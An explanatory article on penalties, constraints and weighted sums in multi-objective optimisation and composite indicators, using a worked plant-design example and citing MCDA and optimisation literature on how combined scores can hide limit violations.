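# Compensable and non-compensable penalties in multi-objective optimisation

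## What makes a penalty compensable?

A penalty is compensable when a large enough gain on something else makes up for it, and non-compensable when no gain can. Multi-objective optimisation deals with choices in which several quantities matter and no option is best on all of them. A common approach is to combine the quantities into a single score and subtract a penalty for whatever the decision-maker wants less of. Specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) classify methods for making such choices in the same way. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, counts weighted sums among the compensatory models, where strength on one criterion offsets weakness on another. Non-compensatory models use thresholds or vetoes to set strict conditions of acceptability.

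### Objectives, limits and three plant designs

An objective is a quantity that the decision-maker wants to be as large or as small as possible. A constraint requires a quantity to stay on one side of a stated value, called the limit. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives the standard form as minimising an objective function f₀(x) over the possible decisions x, subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for each constraint function fᵢ, where bᵢ is the limit. A solution is a decision with the smallest f₀ among those that satisfy every constraint. The violation is the amount by which a decision exceeds a limit, or zero if the decision meets it.

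Suppose a firm must choose one of three plant designs. Each design exposes workers to some hazard, and the exposure limit is 1.0.

| Design | Profit | Exposure | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The constrained problem is to find the highest profit with exposure no greater than 1.0. C exceeds the limit, and B earns more than A, so the answer is B.

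All three designs are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other option improves on any of them in one objective without being worse in another. Getting more profit than A or B offers requires accepting more exposure. A fourth design with profit 12 and exposure 1.0 would not be Pareto-optimal, because B earns more at the same exposure. The firm therefore needs a further rule to choose among the three.

The limit is one such rule. Another is a weighted sum: multiply each quantity by a fixed weight and add the results. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so profit can have a weight of 1 and the score becomes

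score = profit − c × exposure,

where c is the penalty coefficient. With c = 10 the scores are 2 for A, 4 for B and 14 for C. C comes first, although its exposure is 60% above the limit.

The modeller has some choice over which quantity to optimise and which ones to limit. In the lecture notes *Basic Issues in Lagrangian Optimization*, Rockafellar remarks that a modeller often has several expressions of interest and picks one to optimise "somewhat arbitrarily", holding the rest within fixed ranges. After seeing the result, the modeller may well try a different formulation.

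### The substitution rate

The substitution rate is the gain on one objective that exactly makes up for losing one unit of another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive it for the indices that international organisations use to rank countries, but the derivation applies to any smooth score.

Take a score V that depends on several quantities, all of them desirable, and start from an option a. Option b is the same as a, except that it has one unit less of x₁ and s units more of x₂, where s is whatever number makes the two scores equal. To a first approximation, the lost unit lowers the score by ∂V/∂x₁, the partial derivative, which is the rate at which V changes when x₁ alone changes. The gain raises the score by s × ∂V/∂x₂. If the scores are equal, these two changes cancel:

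−∂V/∂x₁ + s × ∂V/∂x₂ = 0, and so s = (∂V/∂x₁) / (∂V/∂x₂).

In a weighted sum, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the partial derivatives are the weights, so the rate is s = w₁/w₂. The approximation becomes exact, and the rate is the same however much of each quantity an option already has. In the plant example, the loss is one more unit of exposure, and the rate is the penalty coefficient c. With c = 10, ten units of profit compensate for one more unit of exposure. Moving from B to C adds 0.6 units of exposure, which 6 units of profit would offset, and the move brings in 16.

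In other scores, the rate varies. If the firm used profit − k × exposure² instead, the rate would be 2k × exposure, so offsetting a small increase in exposure would take twice as much profit at an exposure of 1.6 as at 0.8.

Munda and Nardo argue that a weight in a weighted sum can only be a rate of exchange, which depends on the units used. They therefore consider it a theoretical mistake to give greater weight to the components that matter more, as the OECD guidance they quote does. In their example, a loss of one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income, so the ratio of the species weight to the income weight is 100,000,000. If income is restated per head, the same judgement becomes one percentage point for 100 euros, and the ratio falls to 100. The weight on income has risen by a factor of a million relative to the weight on species. (That conversion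 fits the smallest of their three countries, which has a million inhabitants. In the largest, with five million, 100 million euros comes to 20 euros a head.)

Normalising the data doesn't remove the problem. If each country's income is expressed as a fraction of the highest, the 100 million euros becomes 0.001 when the measure is total income and 0.003125 when it is income per head, so the weights have to change with the measure.

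The method that Munda and Nardo regard as consistent derives weights from judgements of indifference. The firm states what profit would make a design with exposure 1.1 exactly as good as B. If the answer is 15, one unit of profit offsets 0.1 of exposure, and c is 10. With N quantities, this takes N − 1 such judgements, plus the convention that the weights sum to 1. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than rating importance, and that it doesn't work if the options' scores are uncertain.

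### When the offsetting gain exists

A penalty is compensable if the substitution rate is finite and the gain needed to offset the penalty is attainable. The rate is not finite when increasing x₂ does not change the score, because the formula then divides by zero.

The gain needed to offset the penalty must also be attainable. Suppose the firm values profit p at p/(p + 10), which levels off and never reaches 1, and subtracts the violation from that. B scores 14/24, about 0.58. C has a violation of 0.6, so its score stays below 0.4 at any profit. The substitution rate is still finite everywhere: each further unit of violation needs about 58 units of profit at a profit of 14, and 160 at a profit of 30. But the rate rises too fast for any profit to offset the whole violation. A violation of 0.1 would still be compensable, at a profit of about 21.6. Whether a penalty is compensable can therefore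 depend on the size of the violation as well as on the formula.

Compensability can also depend on direction. In a weighted sum, if ten units of profit make up for one unit of exposure, then one unit less of exposure makes up for ten units of lost profit. Decision-makers may not accept both trades. A board might accept lower profit for a safer design but refuse a less safe design for higher profit. *Passive and Active Compensability Multicriteria ANalysis* sets out a method that allows for this asymmetry by taking two criteria at a time and distinguishing the one that compensates from the one that receives compensation. *Multicriteria compensability analysis* (2001) develops the mathematics, with a separate function for each ordered pair of criteria.

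### Penalising a quantity and penalising its violation

The weighted sum above omits the limit of 1.0 and subtracts c for every unit of exposure, including exposure that the limit permits. Replacing c × exposure with c × (exposure − 1.0) doesn't help, because it adds the same constant to every design's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

A penalty on the violation is a different formula:

score = profit − c × max(0, exposure − 1.0).

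This is what textbooks on optimisation usually mean by a penalty. The chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* in Nocedal and Wright's *Numerical Optimization* (2006) describes a function made of the original objective plus one term for each constraint, a term that is positive when an option violates the constraint and zero otherwise. The two formulas can disagree at the same coefficient. With c = 30:

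| Design | Profit − 30 × exposure | Profit − 30 × violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −14 | 10 |
| B | −16 | 14 |
| C | −18 | 12 |

A ranks first when the penalty is on exposure, because B's extra 0.2 of exposure adds 6 to its penalty and only 4 to its profit. B ranks first when the penalty is only on exposure above the limit, because A's penalty stops falling once its exposure is within the limit.

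The substitution rate under the violation penalty is zero up to the limit and c beyond it, so the penalty is still compensable. C loses 18 for its violation, so it would overtake B if its profit rose above 32. Rockafellar also gives a quadratic version, half a coefficient times the square of the violation. Its rate starts from zero at the limit and grows with the violation, so very small violations are hardly penalised.

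An objection to weighted sums of quantities does not automatically apply to penalties on violations. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who train neural networks under non-negotiable requirements should stop adding the constrained quantities to the objective with fixed coefficients. They explicitly exempt the classical methods that penalise violations, which they consider a principled way to solve the constrained problem.

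A violation penalty also differs from a looser limit. *Constraints in linear optimization models* makes this point about "soft" constraints, which permit moderate violation. If the firm raised the limit to 1.6, C would become fully acceptable and would win on profit alone. If the firm keeps the limit at 1.0 and penalises the excess, C's profit must still make up for the penalty on its excess of 0.6.

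### Large penalties, penalties without a price, and exclusion

A very large penalty is still compensable if its rate is finite, though people often speak of it as a prohibition. If the coefficient c on the violation is 1,000, C loses 600 and would need a profit of more than 614 to beat B. None of the three designs comes near that, so the firm chooses B. But a fourth design that earned 700 at an exposure of 1.6 would score 100 and win easily. A large coefficient gives the same result as a prohibition only as long as no option on the list earns enough to offset the penalty.

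A non-compensable penalty holds whatever the list contains. The simplest example is a lexicographic rule that compares violations first and uses profit only to break ties. Under this rule, C ranks below B whether C's profit is 30, 700 or any other amount. C still has a place in the ranking, though. If A and B became unavailable and C's only rival had a profit of 50 and an exposure of 1.9, the rule would favour C because its violation is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.9. Fishburn formally defined noncompensation in 1976, and *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* proposes four more definitions along the same lines.

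Exclusion removes C from the list. If A and B are also removed, leaving only C and the rival design, the constrained problem has no solution. The constraint cannot be used to choose the lesser violation because it does not rank violations. Rockafellar shows that exclusion is equivalent to an infinite penalty. Solving the constrained problem is the same as minimising a function that equals the cost for options that meet every constraint and infinity for all others. Every violation has the same infinite value, whatever its size. An "infinite penalty" in this sense is therefore a way of writing exclusion, and it carries less information than a rule that ranks smaller violations ahead of larger ones.

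Excluding some options also does not prevent compensation among those that remain. Hirsch Hadorn (2021), in *Which Methods Are Useful to Justify Public Policies?*, gives the example of a sustainability index for the Swiss capital market, run by the SIX group. To enter the index, a company must have a rating of at least C+ on a scale from D to A, earn less than 5% of its sales in sectors such as coal, tobacco and armaments, and not appear on the exclusion list of an investors' association. Among the companies that get in, a good score on one component can still offset a poor score on another, as in any additive index.

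### A preference to balance or a requirement to meet

Ramirez and colleagues treat the choice between a penalty and a constraint as a conceptual one that comes before the choice of algorithm. A penalty is the more natural model when the quantity is a soft preference, one objective among several, or a stand-in measure with no clear threshold. A constraint on such a measure would draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem justifies. They recommend a constraint when the quantity has to stay on one side of a meaningful threshold. One practical advantage of a constraint is that its limit has the same units as the quantity, so anyone can check whether an option meets it, whereas a penalty coefficient has no meaning until someone works out how much of one quantity it trades for another.

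Many limits in real models are less firm than they look. Rockafellar's example is a constraint that keeps some expression at or below 5.6. The modeller chose 5.6 as a rough value, partly by guesswork, and might be content with 5.9 if it brought substantial benefits elsewhere. The coefficients in the expression may also be estimates. For such a constraint, he suggests a finite penalty on the excess. He contrasts this case with conditions that nobody would want to relax, such as the requirement that a physical amount not be negative, or an equation that defines one variable in terms of others.

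The opposite error is to put a price on something that has no substitute. Hirsch Hadorn, drawing on Wegner and Pascual's work on ecosystem services, describes ecosystems close to a critical threshold. If a service that meets basic human needs is about to fail, other goods can no longer make up for further losses. She concludes that cost–benefit analysis is the wrong method there because it assumes such trade-offs are legitimate.

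The right model for the plant depends on where the figure of 1.0 came from. If harm to workers rises steadily with exposure and 1.0 is just a round number, a penalty on exposure itself is reasonable, and the firm should be willing to defend its coefficient. If injury begins at 1.0, or the law sets that limit, the firm has a requirement, and C's extra profit cannot make up for violating it. The firm can also combine the two, ruling out exposure above 1.0 and penalising each unit below it. B earns 4 more units of profit than A but adds 0.2 units of exposure, so the firm would build A if it valued avoiding a unit of exposure at more than 20 units of profit.

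## How does a combined score hide a violation?

Suppose the firm penalises exposure above the limit with a coefficient of 20:

score = profit − 20 × max(0, exposure − 1.0).

A scores 10, B scores 14, and C scores 30 − 12 = 18. The firm builds C, the only design that breaks the exposure limit. If the engineers send the board only the scores, the board cannot tell that C exceeds the limit by 60%.

### Different outcomes with the same total

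The formula turns two numbers into one, so nobody can run it backwards. Any design whose profit equals 18 plus 20 times its violation has a score of 18:

| Profit | Exposure | Violation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 0.7 | 0 | 18 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 18 |
| 98 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 18 |

The first of these designs is comfortably within the limit and the last has five times the permitted exposure.

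A board that also knows C's profit can recover the violation, because (30 − 18)/20 = 0.6. But this works only if the score penalises a single limit. If it also penalised water use above some level, the missing 12 units could come from exposure, water or both. Published indices combine far more than two quantities. The 2008 Index of African Governance, for example, had 57 indicators.

A penalty on exposure hides more than a penalty on the violation. With the same coefficient of 20, A and B both score −6 and C scores −2. Every design has a penalty, including the two that comply, so the board can't tell from the presence of a penalty whether a design complies.

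Composite indicators merge many statistics into one figure. *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2019) describes them as opaque measures that can hide questionable choices of method. It adds that they are still usually built as weighted averages, despite repeated calls for rules that do not permit compensation.

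### Rescaling changes the price

Analysts usually rescale quantities before adding them up, so that the result doesn't depend on the units. One common method is to divide by the largest value on the list. Suppose the firm does this to the violations and keeps its coefficient of 20. C has the largest violation, 0.6, which rescales to 1. Its score is then 30 − 20 = 10, so B wins with a score of 14.

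Now someone adds a fourth design, with a profit of 20 and an exposure of 3.4. Its violation is 2.4, which becomes the new maximum. C's rescaled violation drops to 0.25 and its penalty to 5, so its score rises to 25 and it wins. The fourth design scores 0 and nobody would build it, but adding it has cut the penalty per unit of violation from 33.3 units of profit to 8.3. The coefficient is still 20, so a reader who checks only the coefficient will miss the change.

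The same thing happens when an analyst replaces one version of a variable with another. The figures for the three imaginary countries in Munda and Nardo's example show the effect of restating income per head without changing the weights.

| Country | National income (€ million) | Inhabitants (million) | Protected species (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 32,000 | 1 | 60 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 3 | 70 |
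| Largest | 100,000 | 5 | 40 |

Suppose an index divides each variable by the highest value in the group and weights the two results equally. One percentage point of protected species adds 1/70 before weighting, and one million euros of income adds 1/100,000, so a point is worth 100,000/70, or about €1,429 million, in every country. If the index uses income per head instead, the highest value is €32,000, and a point is worth 32,000/70, or about €457 per inhabitant. That is €457 million in the smallest country and €2,286 million in the largest. The change lowers the value of a point by two-thirds in the smallest country and raises it by 60% in the largest, although the published weights remain equal.

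### Prices and importance

A weight in a sum is only a rate of exchange between variables, though readers tend to take a large weight as a sign that the index protects whatever carries it. Importance, as Munda and Nardo put it, belongs to the variable itself. If a government cares more about protected species than about income, that stays true whether statisticians record income in euros or in millions of euros. However heavily a sustainability index weights the environment, enough economic growth will offset environmental losses, and within the environmental part of the index, clean air can offset a loss of drinking water.

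Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, describe a rule in which weights do measure importance. The rule, which goes back to Condorcet, compares options in pairs and gives each criterion's whole weight to the option that does better on it, whatever the size of the difference. If the firm gives exposure a weight of 0.6 and profit 0.4, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, however much profit C earns. Changing the units does not affect the result.

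But A also beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, because A's exposure is slightly lower, so the firm would build A even if B earned a thousand times as much. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that the rule may discard information about how much better one option is than another, but they still consider rules of this kind compulsory for anyone who wants weights to mean importance. *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009) develops such a rule in full.

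### Lowering a coefficient

With a coefficient of 30, C scores 12 and loses to B, but with a coefficient of 20 it wins. The choice switches at 16/0.6, or about 26.7, where C's extra profit equals its penalty. Cutting the coefficient from 30 to 20 therefore has the same effect on the choice as raising the exposure limit to 1.6. Workers and inspectors would notice if the firm raised the limit, because they know the old figure, but a lower coefficient looks like a technical adjustment.

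Ramirez and colleagues make this point about neural network training, as an argument about accountability. Researchers routinely adjust the settings of a training run by trial and error, called hyperparameter tuning, and a penalty coefficient is one of those settings. Lowering it relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning. In one of their hypothetical examples, a classifier is supposed to treat two groups equally, but its developers accept a small gap between the groups for greater accuracy, then report only the accuracy. In another, a language model must never give an unsafe response, but it ends up giving a few because they made it slightly more helpful, and no document records that anyone agreed to this.

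Changing a penalty coefficient to hide a violation looks the same as honest tuning. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A search over penalty coefficients took seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of that target. When a coefficient has already changed several times for good reasons, people are unlikely to question another change.

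Part of their argument applies only to penalties on the quantity itself. Such a formula contains no limit, so anyone can measure the level that the trained model reaches but has nothing to compare it with. A penalty on the violation keeps the limit in the formula, so an inspector who obtains C's exposure of 1.6 can compare it with the limit of 1.0. The argument about the coefficient applies to both kinds of penalty. The firm in the example never changed its limit of 1.0, and it still went from building B to building C.

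### How much the method changes a ranking

Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, tested whether choices of this kind affect rankings of land uses by the services that ecosystems provide. They compared four methods, all of which add up weighted numbers:

- Global scaling places each criterion on a scale from 0 to 100, running from the worst possible value to the best possible one.
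- Local scaling does the same with the worst and best values among the options at hand.
- The analytic hierarchy process turns each option's performance on a criterion into a share of the total for all options.
- Compromise programming measures how far each option falls short of an ideal. In the version they used, it squares the shortfalls, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones with the same sum.

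In an invented case with four options and four equally weighted criteria, option 4 beat option 1 by 65 to 63 under global scaling, but option 1 won by 66 to 58 under local scaling. The data and weights were the same, but the trade-off rates between criteria differed. A move from 0 to 1 on the first criterion made up for a loss of 100 units on the third under global scaling, but only 65 units under local scaling.

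Martin and Mazzotta take this as evidence against the claim, in British guidance from 2009, that the two kinds of scaling should produce the same ranking. The claim is correct if the analyst converts the weights along with the scales, because the trade-off rates between criteria then stay fixed. It fails if the weights stay equal, as they did here.

Option 1 also had the worst possible value on the first criterion, yet it still came first under local scaling. The winner under compromise programming was option 3, which had middling values on most criteria and had come third under both kinds of scaling. Local scaling and compromise programming used the same endpoints and equal weights, so the squaring alone explains the different winner. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the amount of compensation a method permits can decide the outcome.

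Martin and Mazzotta then reanalysed published data on the Kgalagadi District in southern Botswana. An earlier study had compared communal livestock grazing, private cattle ranches, private game ranches and wildlife management areas there, using global scaling with several sets of weights. The data covered nine ecosystem services through 14 indicators. Martin and Mazzotta ran all four methods with seven sets of weights, including one with equal weights.

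With equal weights, communal grazing ranked first under global and local scaling, and wildlife management areas ranked first under the other two methods. Communal grazing did better than wildlife management areas on seven indicators, worse on four and the same on three. It did well on firewood, building materials and water, but its first-place rank hides that it rated low on the diversity of forage species and brought in nothing from trophy hunting and photographic safaris.

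The four methods disagreed about first place under only two of the seven sets of weights, and communal grazing won under every method in the other five. They disagreed on the full ranking under six of the seven. With the stakeholders' original weights, all four produced the same ranking. The Botswana results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from compensation, because most of the methods also differ in scaling, and compromise programming squares the weights as well as the shortfalls.

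### Declared weights and actual influence

The Botswana study changed the method and watched the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, left the method alone and examined how closely each component of a published index is related to the total. Their measure is the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed:

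Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

where y is the total, xᵢ is the component, and E[y | xᵢ] is the average total among units with the same value of xᵢ. If that average follows a straight line, Sᵢ is simply the squared correlation between the component and the total.

Their introductory example is a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one-third. All three ratings have a variance of 1. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. The total has a variance of (3 + 2 × 0.7)/9 = 4.4/9. Its covariance with publications is 1/3, so the squared correlation is (1/9)/(4.4/9), about 0.23. For teaching, the covariance is 1.7/3 and the squared correlation is about 0.66. Teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, despite the equal weights, because people who teach well also tend to score well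 on administration.

They applied the measure to six published indices. For two university rankings from 2008, Saltelli and colleagues rescaled the results to add up to 100%, which makes them easier to compare with the declared weights:

| Ranking | Component | Declared weight | Share of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times Higher Education Supplement | Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
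| Times Higher Education Supplement | Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 24% |
| Times Higher Education Supplement | Staff per student | 20% | 9% |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Alumni with major prizes | 10% | 15% |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Staff with major prizes | 20% | 16% |

The ratio of staff to students was the Times ranking's main measure of teaching, and it had less than half of its declared weight.

The widest gap was in the Sustainable Society Index, which covers 151 countries. Two of its five parts, Sustainable Use of Resources and Sustainable World, each have a weight of 2/7. Holding the first constant would remove roughly two-thirds of the variation in the total, while holding the second constant would remove less than 10%. Countries that do well on some parts of the index tend to do badly on others, so the differences cancel in the sum.

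The squared correlation between countries' total scores and their Sustainable World scores is 0.02, so a straight-line prediction from a country's total would account for about 2% of the variation in its Sustainable World score. Two countries with the same total could therefore have very different Sustainable World scores, and the total would hide the difference.

In the 2009 Human Development Index, by contrast, the components are strongly and positively correlated, so a country's total is a good guide to each of them. The declared weights range from 11% to 33%, but all four components have an influence of about 0.8, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". A total conceals most when doing well on one component goes with doing badly on another, as at the plant, where the more profitable designs are more hazardous.

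Developers can't always give each component its declared influence by choosing other weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do this for the five indices that add up their components (the sixth, the 2010 Human Development Index, multiplies them). Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution without negative weights, and it required 0.41 for Sustainable World and 0.16 for Sustainable Use of Resources. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method for constructing composites in which the contributions to the variance match weights chosen in advance.

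These results don't show that the indices trade components off at the wrong rates. In the Sustainable Society Index, losing one point on Sustainable World still lowers a country's score exactly as much as losing one point on Sustainable Use of Resources. Some discrepancy between weight and influence is also built into the comparison, because influence is proportional to the square of the weight when components are uncorrelated and have equal variances. A component with twice the weight then has four times the influence. But Paruolo and colleagues do establish that declared weights are often a misleading guide to what drives a ranking.

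### Publishing the components

A defender of combined scores can reply that the problem is poor reporting, since the engineers could have sent the board the exposures as well as the totals. The weights in most indices are also public. In its 2009 report, which Paruolo and colleagues quote, the commission led by Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi counts the openness of the weighting procedures as a strength of the literature on composite indicators, but objects that developers seldom spell out or justify the value judgements that the weights imply.

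An explicit price has an advantage over a limit. If the firm publishes its coefficient of 20, its workers know that it would accept another unit of exposure above the limit for more than 20 units of profit, and they can object that the figure is too low. A firm that enforces the limit also makes a trade-off. By building B, it gives up 16 units of profit to avoid 0.6 units of exposure, or about 26.7 units of profit per unit of exposure, but the firm never has to state or defend that rate.

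Some critics of compensatory methods accept part of this reply. Munda (2017), in *On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, argues that converting every effect of a policy into money and adding them up leaves little chance of understanding the separate effects. But he grants that presenting the background data makes an analysis more transparent. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) requires any aggregation method, compensatory or not, to let users see how performance on the individual criteria leads to the overall score.

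For the plant, adequate reporting would take one line per design:

| Design | Profit | Exposure | Limit | Violation | Penalty at 20 per unit | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 12 | 18 |

This deals with each kind of concealment described above. The board can see that C breaks the limit. The violation is in its original units, so rescaling can't hide how heavily it is penalised, and anyone with last year's table can see whether the coefficient has changed. The column for the limit is essential because readers can't interpret an exposure of 1.6 without knowing what is allowed. The exposure figure also must not be an average that hides much higher exposures for some workers.

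But C still has the highest score, so if the firm follows its formula, it will build C even though the table shows the violation. Publishing the table may embarrass the firm into overriding the result, but then the board is applying a rule that the formula doesn't contain. For the formula to select B, the firm must either raise the coefficient above 26.7 or stop letting profit offset exposure above the limit. Raising the coefficient works only until the firm considers an option with a more profitable violation.

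## When can no choice of weights find the best permitted option?

If the firm penalises only the exposure above the limit, a large enough coefficient makes it build B. If it penalises exposure itself, with the score profit − c × exposure, no coefficient does. B beats A only if c is below 20, because B's extra 4 units of profit have to outweigh an extra penalty of 0.2c. B beats C only if c is above 26.7, because C's extra 16 units of profit have to fall short of an extra penalty of 0.6c. No number is both below 20 and above 26.7. C wins at every coefficient below 25, and A wins at every coefficient above it:

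| c | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | −9.2 | −10 | −8.4 | C |
| 25 | −10 | −11 | −10 | A and C tie |
| 26 | −10.8 | −12 | −11.6 | A |

B is the most profitable design within the limit, but it comes last in all three rows. Whatever value of c the firm chooses, it will get either a plant that breaks the limit or one that earns 4 units less profit than B and is safer than the limit requires.

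### Supported and unsupported points

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with exposure along the bottom and profit up the side. Designs with the same score lie on a straight line that rises by c units of profit per unit of exposure, and changing the weights changes its slope. A higher line means a higher score. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, describe maximising a weighted sum as moving such a line towards the edge of the attainable region until the two just touch.

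The line through A and C has a slope of 20/0.8 = 25 and reaches a profit of 15 at an exposure of 1.0. B earns only 14 at that exposure, so it lies just below the line. Whatever weights the firm chooses, either A or C will therefore score higher than B.

A and C are supported points, meaning Pareto-optimal options that some choice of weights selects. B is Pareto-optimal but unsupported. The general description uses the convex hull, which is the set of all outcomes and all mixtures of them. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three positions on it, and B's profit determines which one B occupies:

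- With a profit of 16, B would be a corner of the hull, and it would win for any c between 23.3 and 30.
- With a profit of 15, B would lie on the edge between A and C. It would tie with both at c = 25 and never win outright.
- With its actual profit of 14, B is inside the hull and never wins.

For this to work, the hull must also include every outcome that is worse than one of the mixtures. Otherwise it would be just the triangle ABC, and B would be one of its corners. *ParetoChat* (2026) says more briefly that supported points lie on the boundary of the hull of attainable outcomes. That is true, but B is also on the boundary of the triangle, so this description doesn't distinguish it from A and C.

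A firm with many sites could put such a mixture into practice by building A at three-quarters of them and C at the rest, for an average profit of 15 and an average exposure of 1.0. B is unsupported because this mixture beats it. However, a firm with one site cannot mix options, and workers at the C plants would face C's exposure, not the average.

Authors differ on whether a weight may be zero. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) requires every weight to be positive. One reason is that if exposure had zero weight, a design with C's profit but more exposure would tie with C. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) warns that the literature defines "supported" in several conflicting ways. According to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026), these definitions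 coincide for combinatorial problems with two objectives. B is unsupported under all of them.

*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that most Pareto-optimal solutions may be unsupported in problems with whole-number decisions, such as how many machines to buy.

Whether an option is supported also depends on the other options on the list. B cannot win at any coefficient while the list includes C, which the firm is not allowed to build. If the firm removes C first, B wins at any coefficient below 20.

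The weighted sum works correctly for a firm that would trade exposure for profit at a constant rate. Such a firm should never choose B, because C is better at any rate below 25 and A is better at any rate above 25. The method fails only if the firm has a limit or its rate changes with exposure.

### Why convex problems are different

Suppose instead that the firm can build a plant with any exposure, and that profit is 20 × √exposure. Each further unit of exposure then adds less profit than the last. With a limit of 1.0, the firm's best choice is an exposure of 1.0, which gives a profit of 20. The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the maximum profit rises as the limit is relaxed. Under a limit L, the maximum profit is 20√L, which rises at a rate of 10 when L is 1.0, so the multiplier is 10.

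Without the limit, and with a penalty coefficient of 10, the weighted sum is 20√exposure − 10 × exposure. It is highest where 10/√exposure = 10, at an exposure of 1.0, which is also the constrained optimum.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that this works for convex problems in general. Let f be the cost to minimise and g the quantity subject to a limit. (In the plant, f is profit with its sign reversed.) The proof assumes that both functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below it. The set of possible decisions must be convex too, the solution x* must not lie on its edge, and a multiplier λ must exist. The proof has three steps:

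1. At the constrained optimum, the slopes of cost and constraint balance: ∇f(x*) + λ∇g(x*) = 0. If they did not, a small move could lower the cost without breaking the limit.
2. The left-hand side is also the slope of the weighted sum f + λg, so the weighted sum is flat at x*.
3. Since λ is never negative, f + λg is itself convex. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so a point where it is flat must be a minimum.

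The first two steps also hold for non-convex problems. Only the third requires convexity, which guarantees that a flat point is a lowest point. Without convexity, a flat point may instead be a peak.

This result is limited because a finite multiplier may not exist. If profit is 20√exposure, a coefficient c leads to an exposure of 100/c², which is never zero. A plant with no exposure and no profit is still Pareto-optimal, but only a score that ignores profit would select it. Jakob and Blume's statement that positive weights can reach any point of a convex front therefore needs an exception for end points like this one. In *Mathematical Programming Techniques in Multiobjective Optimization*, Ehrgott (2007) calls Pareto-optimal solutions "properly efficient" if the trade-offs between objectives stay bounded, which excludes such points.

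The correct option may also tie with others, even with the correct coefficient. If the firm could mix A and C in any proportion, every mixture would score −10 at c = 25, including those above the limit. Ramirez and colleagues guarantee a unique answer only if f is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

Even where the theorem applies in full, the firm has to know the multiplier, which it usually learns by solving the constrained problem. Trying evenly spaced coefficients instead works less well, because the resulting exposures are unevenly spaced. In the square-root example, coefficients of 5, 10, 15 and 20 lead to exposures of 4, 1, 0.44 and 0.25. Hasan (2023), in *Multi-objective Optimization*, lists this uneven coverage among the drawbacks of weighted sums.

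### A smooth problem with no working coefficient

The plant has only three designs, with gaps between them, but the same problem can occur without gaps. Ramirez and colleagues give an example, adapted from two blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε is between 0 and 1.

On this interval, cos x falls from 1 to 0 while sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the best permitted x is the largest one within the limit, x* = arcsin ε. If ε is 0.5, x* is π/6, or about 0.52, and cos x* is about 0.87.

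The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative, so the graph bends downwards and its lowest value must be at one end of the interval. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

| Coefficient | Minimiser | sin x | cos x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c < 1 | π/2 | 1, above every permitted limit | 0 |
| c = 1 | both ends | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
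| c > 1 | 0 | 0, well within the limit | 1, the highest possible cost |

The value of ε appears nowhere in the table. Whatever the limit is, the weighted sum returns one of the same two points.

Using the Lagrange multiplier as the coefficient doesn't help here, although it would solve a convex problem. The multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), and with this coefficient the weighted sum equals cos(x − x*)/cos x*. The sum is flat at x*, as the first two steps of the proof require, but only because it is largest there, which makes the right answer the worst point on the interval. When ε is 0.5, the coefficient is about 0.58, and the sum is 1 at x = 0, 0.58 at π/2 and 1.15 at x*.

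On a graph of sin x against cos x, the attainable outcomes form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Smaller is better on both axes, and every point on the arc is Pareto-optimal. The straight line between the two ends passes closer to the origin than the arc does, so every point except the ends is unsupported. The entire front bulges away from the origin, whereas in the example with A, B and C only a small section around B does.

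Ramirez and colleagues point out that to know beforehand whether the limit falls in a dent in the trade-off curve, the modeller needs to know the curve's shape around the limit, and finding that shape means solving the constrained problem.

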